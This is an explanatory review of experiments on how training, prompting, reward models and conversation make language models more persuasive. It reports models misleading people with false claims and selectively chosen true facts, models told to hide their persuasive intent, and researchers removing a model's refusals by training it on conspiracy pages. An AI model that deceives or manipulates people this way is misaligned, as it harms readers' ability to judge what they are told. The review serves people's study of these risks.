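# How added capabilities make language models better at manipulating and controlling people, and the evidence for each

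## What a language model does by itself, and how an added capability is measured

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict, and so to write, more text. By itself it does nothing else, but few people encounter a model in that state. Companies, campaigns, governments and criminals give it further training, instructions, data about the reader, a memory, or the means to send email and make telephone calls. Some post its text from many accounts, and some use it to read what other people write. Each addition may make the system better at changing what people believe and do, or at watching and restricting them. The difference an addition makes is its added capability. Researchers have measured that difference for some additions in trials with tens of thousands of people, while for others the evidence is little more than a handful of observed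 cases.

### From predicted words to a working system

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" to explain how a language model generates text. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), such as 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it produces a marker that ends the reply. A chatbot writes everything this way, including recipes and arguments for lower speed limits.

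The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the program predicts the next token across billions of tokens of text, and each wrong prediction leads to a small change in the weights that makes the right token more likely. A model with only this training is poor at conversation. When users told an early model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it answered "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", which is likely to appear next to that request in a list of exercises but doesn't answer it. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has chosen the better one, and then on problems with checkable solutions.

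The "plain model" in persuasion research is rarely one trained only to predict text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), even the open-source baseline models had already been trained on 100,000 example dialogues. Such trials therefore measure what a capability adds to a working chatbot.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, draw the related line between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model. ChatGPT is a system, which joins several models to a chat window, content filters and web access. The parts that bear on influence act at different places in the loop:

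- Post-training changes the weights themselves.
- Prompts change the text that the model reads before it writes. An operator can also set a system prompt, which the software silently places ahead of the user's words.
- Personal data enters in much the same way, for instance as a few lines on the reader's age, politics and worries, though developers can also train on it.
- Memory makes up for a gap in the basic design. When a conversation ends, the model keeps nothing from it, unless the software saves notes and feeds them in next time.
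- Tools act on the output. The software treats certain pieces of generated text as commands, runs the search or sends the email, and adds the result to the text so far. A model that works through a series of such steps is an agent.
- Many accounts give the output more routes to readers, and can make one author look like a crowd.
- Monitoring reverses the direction. People's messages go in, and what comes out is a label or a flag on which somebody can act.

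### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and control

Persuasion, in the strict sense, means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. A colleague who shows you the fuel bills of two cars is persuading you. Manipulation works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness, so that they cannot properly judge the influence: a seller invents a rival buyer to hurry you into signing. Coercion relies on threats, as when a landlord tells a tenant to drop a complaint or leave. Control of people means steering or restricting what they do by watching them and attaching consequences, or by deciding what they can see and say. An employer who reads staff messages and cuts the shifts of anyone who mentions a union is controlling people, and nobody in that workplace need have changed their mind about anything. (AI safety researchers also use "control" for the containment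 of AI systems, which is a different subject.)

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful treatment of the boundary between the first two. It uses "persuasion" as the umbrella term and splits it into rational persuasion and manipulation. A model's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape beliefs, preferences or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to shape them by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Both definitions depend on what the output is likely to do, so they can be applied without settling whether a model can intend anything. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, but output can also be manipulative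 without any falsehood, for example by playing on someone's guilt.

The distinction can be hard to apply. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach cites sound medical evidence for exercise while shaming the client about their body. Philosophers also dispute whether manipulation has to be covert. Even a fair process can have a bad result, as when an honest argument for a nutritious meal harms a child whose allergy nobody knew about. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore distinguish harm in the process of influence from harm in its outcome.

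Most experimenters measure how far an opinion moved and call the movement "persuasion", however the model brought it about. In the 2025 trials of Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A persuasive effect in these studies is therefore a measure of influence, which may mix legitimate persuasion with manipulation. Tests of manipulation need a different design that examines how the opinion was changed.

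### The standard experiment

Those 2025 trials, with 76,977 participants, followed the usual design. British adults read a statement about a political issue and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group chatted with a model instructed to argue for a stance the researchers had chosen beforehand. The chats could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns over about nine minutes. In other versions, people read a single message instead. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the treatment group minus that in the control group.

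In an invented example, both groups start at 50, the treatment group ends at 62 and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 10 percentage points rather than 12, because the control group rose by two points without any persuasion. Subtracting those two points is valid because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with a model about a neutral topic, so that simply talking to a chatbot could not explain the result. Many teams also preregister their trials, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data so that they cannot pick the most flattering comparison later.

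The same average shift can come from small changes in many people or large changes in a few. A study would find an average shift of ten points if everyone shifted by ten, and also if one person in five shifted by fifty and the rest didn't shift.

### Points and per cent

Measuring an added capability takes two such effects and one more subtraction:

*added capability = effect of the system with the part − effect of the same system without it*

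Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot moves opinion by 10 points, and by 11 when it has a profile of the reader. The profile adds one percentage point, which makes the chatbot 10% more persuasive. Confusing the two figures can lead to large errors. The largest gain from post-training in the 2025 trials was 51%. On an effect of 8 points, a 51% increase gives 8 × 1.51, or about 12 points. Adding 51 points would give 59, enough to move a typical firm opponent to firm support in a single chat, and no trial described here has found such an effect.

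When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to supply facts and evidence, their persuasive effect rose from 8.34 to 10.60 points, a gain of 2.26 points, or 27%. They also tried a reward model, a second model that scores several candidate replies so that the system can send the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, but added only 0.63 points on average across a set of commercial models. The gain from an added capability therefore depends on the starting system, and a figure measured on one system can't be assumed to hold for another without a new test.

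If the groups with and without an added capability share a control group, that group's average cancels out when one effect is subtracted from the other, so a study can estimate the points the capability adds from the two treatment groups alone. It cannot express those points as a percentage increase without also knowing the size of the effect without the capability. Some studies instead report odds ratios, which compare the odds of agreeing and can be converted into points only if the starting level is known.

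Detecting a small effect from an added capability takes a large study. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison between two groups of 500 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the one-point gain in the example above. Reducing the error to half a point takes 5,000 people in each group, or fewer if the analysts adjust for each person's initial rating. A small trial that finds no benefit from an added capability is therefore weak evidence against a benefit of a point or two.

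### Models against human persuaders

One way to set a baseline for a model's persuasiveness, before anyone looks for the best additions, is to compare it with a person doing the same job. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that did so, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that puts the models half a point ahead, with a confidence interval from about one point behind to about two points ahead. The models and the human persuaders were therefore roughly equal, though both may have influenced participants a good deal.

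The results behind this average vary widely, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format (a single message or a conversation) or the topic explained these differences. None of the three had a reliable effect on its own. Together they accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies, with conversations doing better than single messages and health topics better than politics. But that analysis fitted five coefficients to 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have fitted noise. The evidence suggests that results vary a lot with the set-up, but it is too weak to rank the causes.

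The baseline is also limited to studies found by May 2025, which tested models from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, newer models beat both ordinary people and champion debaters in text conversations.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Randomised trials with people are the best evidence of how much a capability adds, because they measure how the system affects real people with and without it. Tests on simulated users, in which a second model plays the person, are weaker evidence because the model may not respond as a real person would. They are cheap, though, and spare real people any harm, and researchers can still use them to compare a system with and without a given capability.

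Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their view. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. The models played the original poster and judged each reply. Their agreement with the real posters ran from 0.079 to 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many, so a simulated test could overstate or understate persuasion. Using a panel of several models would not help much, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which is a serious flaw in any test of emotional influence.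 Simulated users are still useful for finding out what a model will write under given instructions, but they are a poor guide to how far a reader's view would move.

Reports of misuse are the weakest evidence on this question because they have no comparison group, so a fraud that used a model might have worked without one. Bengio and colleagues note that most of the evidence on harm from fake AI-generated content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement, and that victims of fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment. Such reports can still show that somebody outside a laboratory has used an added capability, which neither kind of test can show.

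Even a good trial may not show how much a capability changes what people do if it measures only their stated beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 British adults. Models urged all but a control group to sign real petitions under their own names, and in two studies the chats raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 points. The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second, though with so few conditions the studies could have missed a moderate correlation. Instructing the model to supply information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signing, which it raised by 16.2 points,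 compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A capability that adds two points to stated belief may therefore add more, less or nothing to action.

Fewer trials measure whether the change lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again one month after the first of the 2025 studies and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. An initial shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. But this was a paid survey, so people had a reason to sit through the conversation. Signing a petition also takes little effort. Outside a study, people can close the window, they hear from the other side, and they may face consequences for being wrong. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues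 judged the evidence on how well AI influence works under those conditions to be limited.

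## Conversation, prompting and training for persuasion

The British trials that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025 provide the fullest measurements of how individual additions affect a chatbot's persuasiveness. The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with a total of 76,977 participants. Many people joined more than one experiment, so the number of individuals was 42,357, based on recruitment platform accounts. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers then checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations.

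The trials randomly assigned each person to a version of the system, which allows separate estimates of the effects of several additions. The table lists the main estimates, in percentage points on the 0–100 opinion scale. "Open" models are those that anyone can download and retrain.

| What changed | Effect without it | Added effect | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 | 48% |
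| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 | 52% |
| Ten times more computation in pretraining (projected) | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.34 | 2.26 | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations, open models | 7.3 | 0.26 | within chance |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |

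(The paper gives 41% for conversation with GPT-4o, but its own figures work out at 48%.) Data about the reader added 0.43 points.

### Conversation and model size

In a conversation, a model can answer the particular objection a person raises, which a fixed text cannot do. But the persuasive advantage of conversation over a written message had almost disappeared a month later. Among people who answered the survey again, talking to GPT-4o still had an effect of 3.17 points, compared with 3.00 for reading its message. The group that read the message was small, so the true difference could be a point or two in either direction. Still, a campaign that wants to influence a vote several weeks away can't assume that a conversation will persuade people more than a written message.

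Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations in its pretraining. They gave one set of open models identical chat training, so that size was the main difference between them. The smallest, with half a billion weights, moved opinion by 1.24 points, and the largest, with 405 billion, by 8.70. Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points on average.

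The trend disappeared among commercial models, where the estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in computation, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Developers post-train these models in different, unpublished ways, and those differences can affect persuasiveness more than size does. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers believe the two are the same size. That is slightly more than the 3.19 points that the trend across all models predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. Only OpenAI knows what it changed between the versions, so we cannot tell from this comparison which part of post-training made the difference.

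Research on model size and persuasion began with single messages. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of 24 models, also led by Hackenburg, in which each person read one message and the most advanced models dated from 2024. That comparison found diminishing returns to size. The later trials suggest that size may increase persuasiveness more in conversation than in a single message.

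### Instructions

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still change its prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight prompts. In the simplest, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In four others, they told it to use facts and evidence, storytelling, tactics from debates in the British Parliament, or signs that people like the reader already agreed. For "moral reframing", they told it to tie its case to the reader's own values, and for "deep canvassing", to draw out the reader's views at length before arguing. In the last prompt, they let it mix all of these strategies as it liked.

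Prompting the model to use facts and evidence worked best. The second-best strategy beat the plain instruction by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than it. Both techniques come from research on human campaigners, and they may still work for humans, because people may find a chatbot less empathic than a canvasser, which would weaken any method that relies on people feeling understood.

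### Training on successful persuasion

The researchers also tried two ways of teaching models from conversations that had already worked. The simpler is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The team took its examples from the first experiment, leaving out conversations with models that had persuaded less in conversation than GPT-4o had with a single message. For the rest, they predicted each person's final opinion from the initial opinion, the issue, and details such as age and politics, and kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They then trained two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger 405B, on the resulting 9,270 conversations, going through the full set three times.

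This produced no detectable gain in persuasion. One likely reason is that a single person's change of mind is a noisy measure of how persuasive the model was. Some of the selected participants would have changed their minds whatever the model wrote, and a model that imitates a whole conversation copies its useless parts along with the useful ones.

The reward model worked better. The team took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one off after every turn, so that a single chat became several training examples. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o to read an unfinished conversation and predict how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end. It also learned to predict the person's next reply, their ratings of the chat, and whether they would give the latest message a thumbs-up, which helped to stop it from memorising quirks of the data. In the later experiments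 the reward model chose among 12 or 20 drafts from the writing model at each turn, and the writing model's own weights stayed as they were. (A developer could use the same machinery to select for users' approval, or for sales.)

This method made the small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, about 50% more persuasive, bringing it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with modest resources could build highly persuasive systems. That is plausible, but the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to score its replies, and that scorer had been trained on tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes. Anyone without such data would have to collect it first.

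Commercial models gained little from the reward model, which had no effect on them in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. This may be because their drafts are more alike, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them. The figures could also understate what the method can do, because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same prompt. A system that could choose between a story and a list of statistics, for example, would have more varied drafts.

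A much smaller experiment had the opposite result: imitation training made the model more persuasive, but further training on preferences did not. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that another developer had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first trained it on web pages that promote conspiracy theories, which ended the refusals. Next they trained it to imitate arguments from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Finally, they paired arguments for the same claim where one had clearly persuaded readers more than the other, and trained the model to favour the more persuasive one. Their method, identity preference optimisation, minimises (*h* − 1/2τ)², where *h* is how far training has widened the gap between the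 log-probabilities of the winning and losing arguments, and τ sets the target. The fixed target keeps the model from drifting too far from its earlier state.

The 835 American participants each read ten texts, one per political issue. One group read neutral texts, one read texts by GPT-4, and each of the other three read texts from the Llama model after a different stage of training. All the texts except the neutral ones were written for the reader's profile. Attitudes moved by 0.056 on the study's scale after neutral texts, by 0.103 after texts from the model's conspiracy stage, and by 0.178 after texts from the model once it had been trained on persuasive arguments. The difference between the last two is 0.30 standard deviations. The preference stage then added 0.03 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

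Several limitations weaken this evidence. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, and they measured attitudes only straight after each text. The training instructions changed along with the examples, from giving a truthful opinion in the conspiracy stage to making a text more persuasive in the next, so some of the gain may come from the wording of the request. The preference stage reused the arguments from the stage before, so the model had little new to learn from it. GPT-4's texts moved people no further than neutral ones did, although a single message from GPT-4o moved British participants by six points. Either GPT-4's texts were weak or the experiment was poor at detecting persuasion.

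The two studies' findings on imitation can both be correct, because imitation may help a model that has just been trained on conspiracy pages but add almost nothing to a chatbot that already argues competently.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that much of what they found can be explained by information density, which is the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether true or false. Models persuade more when they make more of these claims, and the successful prompts and training methods led them to do so. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

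Across the eight prompts, density and persuasion correlated at 0.77 (interval 0.09 to 0.99), and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. The researchers also predicted the average number of claims for every combination of model, prompt, training and personal data, and compared these predictions with the shifts in opinion. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect that the combinations could explain, and for 75% among commercial models. Both figures describe differences between versions of the system, not between people. A model can also produce claims faster than any human, an advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues later tested against expert persuaders.

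Participants were randomly assigned to prompts, so the information prompt must have caused both the extra claims and the extra persuasion. But nobody randomised the number of claims separately. Asking for facts may also make replies longer or more confident, and either change could make them more persuasive. The results for the reward model suggest that claim density explains only part of the persuasion. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, the rate across the prompts, those would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it gained. Unless each claim had a much larger effect with the reward model, most of that gain came from something else, perhaps better-chosen claims.

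Chen and colleagues gave the same information prompt to newer models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans, and overall it made no difference. They measured the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side on immigration or the minimum wage. The prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The GPT-4.1 drop was well outside the margin of error. The effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4 to 20.3 and that of xAI's Grok 4 from 10.4 to 13.7, but those gains are less certain. When another model rated the transcripts, the use of named sources and numbers was not associated with attitude change. Suggesting something concrete to do, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association. These are only correlations, and a model may suggest a petition to someone who is already being persuaded.

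The newer experiments covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the older ones, so they do not overturn the older results. They do show that instructing a model to use more facts can backfire. In separate experiments, Lin and colleagues barred models from using facts at all, but this is no cleaner a test because, as Chen and colleagues object, such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general.

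### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of each claim in the British trials from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

The changes that increased persuasion most also reduced accuracy. Under the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was also more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning, which had not made them more persuasive,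 raised it by 4.9 points. Model size was an exception, since among open models with identical chat training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. A model told to produce many facts may run short of true ones. When the researchers told Llama 405B to make information up, it became no more persuasive; the estimate was 0.73 points lower, which is within chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. But the wider data showed the same pattern: among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive.

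Someone who cared only about persuading people would use every method at once. To estimate the combined effect, the team used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each conversation would be from the system's settings, then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who were initially opposed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. The selected conversations also contained about seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in the average conversation. They had 22.5 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

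### Whether persuasion needs the truth

Conspiracy theories are a sharper test than political positions, which are seldom simply true or false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The experiments had no control group, but earlier work with the same method had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted about something else.

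In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o after extra training had removed nearly all its safeguards. It raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. In the second experiment, ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. In both experiments, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

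Truth did have an advantage among the largest changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The false beliefs were also easy to undo. A second chat, in which the model rebutted its earlier false claims, lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first chat. A real victim would be unlikely to get such a correction, which came immediately from the same source and admitted the deception.

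In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When told to argue for a theory, it made clearly false claims 5.9% of the time, down from 22.8% in the previous experiment, and belief rose by only 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, at 11.0 points. The rise in belief was smaller partly because the model did not promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the accuracy instruction.

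True statements misled people even without the instruction. In the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first two experiments, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, where a model picks suggestive facts, leaves out the context and lets the reader draw the false conclusion. This is still manipulation, because the reader can't weigh what the model omitted. It is also hard to catch, since a fact-checker checking each claim will find little to correct.

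The fourth experiment compared four leading models of early 2026, all explicitly permitted to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. False claims made up 41% of Claude's total, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, so the models that made more false claims were again not more persuasive. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was told to, and argued against it in most of the others, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that mostly declines to promote falsehoods, but this safeguard lasts only while the developer controls the model. Dalmiere and colleagues, for example, removed the last refusals from a small open model with one round of training on conspiracy pages.

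Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theories reduced the share of people who would post in support by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised it by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, and had no detectable effect with Gemini. Nobody published these posts, but if real behaviour is similar, it will be harder for a model to get people to spread a belief than to change what they privately believe.

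## Frontier models against skilled human persuaders

Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven older studies and found that, on average, the models were about as persuasive as people. That average doesn't show how newer models would do against skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues studied this question in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

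The first three experiments followed the usual design, with conversations of about 14 minutes, each on one of ten British policy positions. The software decided at random whether the persuader was a person or a model, and participants did not learn which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. They were all instructed to use facts and evidence, which had worked best in the 2025 trials.

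### The human persuaders

The researchers recruited four groups of people. The first was a cross-section of British adults from Prolific, a paid research website. The second was the 87 best performers in a three-week, four-round tournament in which 1,154 such adults competed to change strangers' minds. The third was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policy positions they could argue best, and the other groups had to argue the same ones. The fourth was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

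In all but the first group, the top four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation. The bonus averaged about £8 and increased with their effect relative to the model's. The table gives effects in points on the 0–100 scale, relative to the control group.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect | Models' lead |
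|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice chats | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice chats | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill did matter among the humans. The tournament winners moved opinion by 2.5 points more than the random group and did about as well as the professional canvassers. But the debaters, who had competed for nearly nine years on average, were only about a point better than the tournament winners, while the models moved opinion by about 13 points.

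No individual did better than the models either. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received extra coaching. Each person held at most about two dozen conversations, so the researchers moved individual estimates towards the group average to reduce noise. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the models' if tested alone, which is fewer than chance would produce. The models also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

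The format suited the models because the chats were written and had no opponent, whereas debaters train to speak and much of their skill lies in rebutting opponents. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, which also stopped people from using material they had written in advance. The persuaders were strangers to the participants, so a friend or family doctor might do better. The participants had also chosen to take part and were earning about £12 an hour. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that the models' lead probably does not extend outside the lab.

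### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides. They first invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and ask what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

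After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. The models' lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with the models' average over three experiments, while the 6.0 compares them only with the models they originally faced.) The debaters' own effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance. About half of the narrowing therefore came from the models doing slightly worse the second time.

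The other test slowed the models down. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers now delayed the models' replies by an average of 92 seconds and instructed them to write messages of about human length. Models follow such instructions only loosely, so the team reset the requested length every day with this formula:

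*requested length = (E − pM) / (1 − p)*

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *p* is the share of conversations already collected, and *M* is the model's average length so far. If the debaters average 50 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment, the formula gives a target of 40 words for the second half, so that the model's overall average is 50.

With these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Models without the limits were 4.2 points more persuasive than models with them, a larger difference than any prompt or training method produced in the 2025 trials. Over a conversation, an unrestricted model wrote roughly 1,900 words, while a coached debater wrote fewer than 300.

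### Volume or skill

The result is strong evidence that the models' lead depends on how much they can write in the time available. If they had won through better rhetoric, they should have kept some of their lead in short messages. The human persuaders' choice of technique also made little difference. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those in which they relied on facts.

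Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words persuade by raising information density. The length limits cut the models' claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between models and humans.

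Their own figures suggest that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. Even after a 54% increase, the coached debaters made only four to five claims per conversation, yet they matched models that made about 12. The debaters' claims were evidently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose or explained their arguments better. The experiment also changed message length and reply speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. A wait of a minute and a half for each reply could make people less attentive.

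It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular reader finds convincing. Readers might also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case without examining them, which would be closer to manipulation than to persuasion. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

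### From opinions to donations and signatures

Persuaders who are better at changing opinions may not be better at getting people to act, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and measured how much of it they donated to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

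Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the model raised it by 21.3p. Most of the model's advantage came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers. Participants also rated the model above the canvassers on all seven persuasive methods the researchers asked about. The gap was widest on helping them form a concrete plan to give.

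The extra donations from all 1,528 people who talked to the model came to only about £325. Participants also gave from a bonus they had just received, which may be easier to give away than money already in the bank. Nobody slowed the model down in this experiment, so it is unknown whether volume explains its lead in fundraising, as it seems to for changing opinions.

The petition trials by Hackenburg and colleagues required more of participants in one respect, since to sign they had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign, and press a button. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The researchers instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

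The first of these trials also measured giving. After a persuasive chat, people donated about 8p more of a bonus worth between 50p and £4 to the organisation behind the petition. When they could redirect the money they had raised to another charity, they were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with that organisation. In a tedious task that earned the organisation 3p per click, they clicked only 2.3 more times out of 100, and that effect was no longer reliable when the petition on child poverty was excluded. The donations may have been smaller than in the Save the Children experiment because the models were instructed to win signatures rather than donations.

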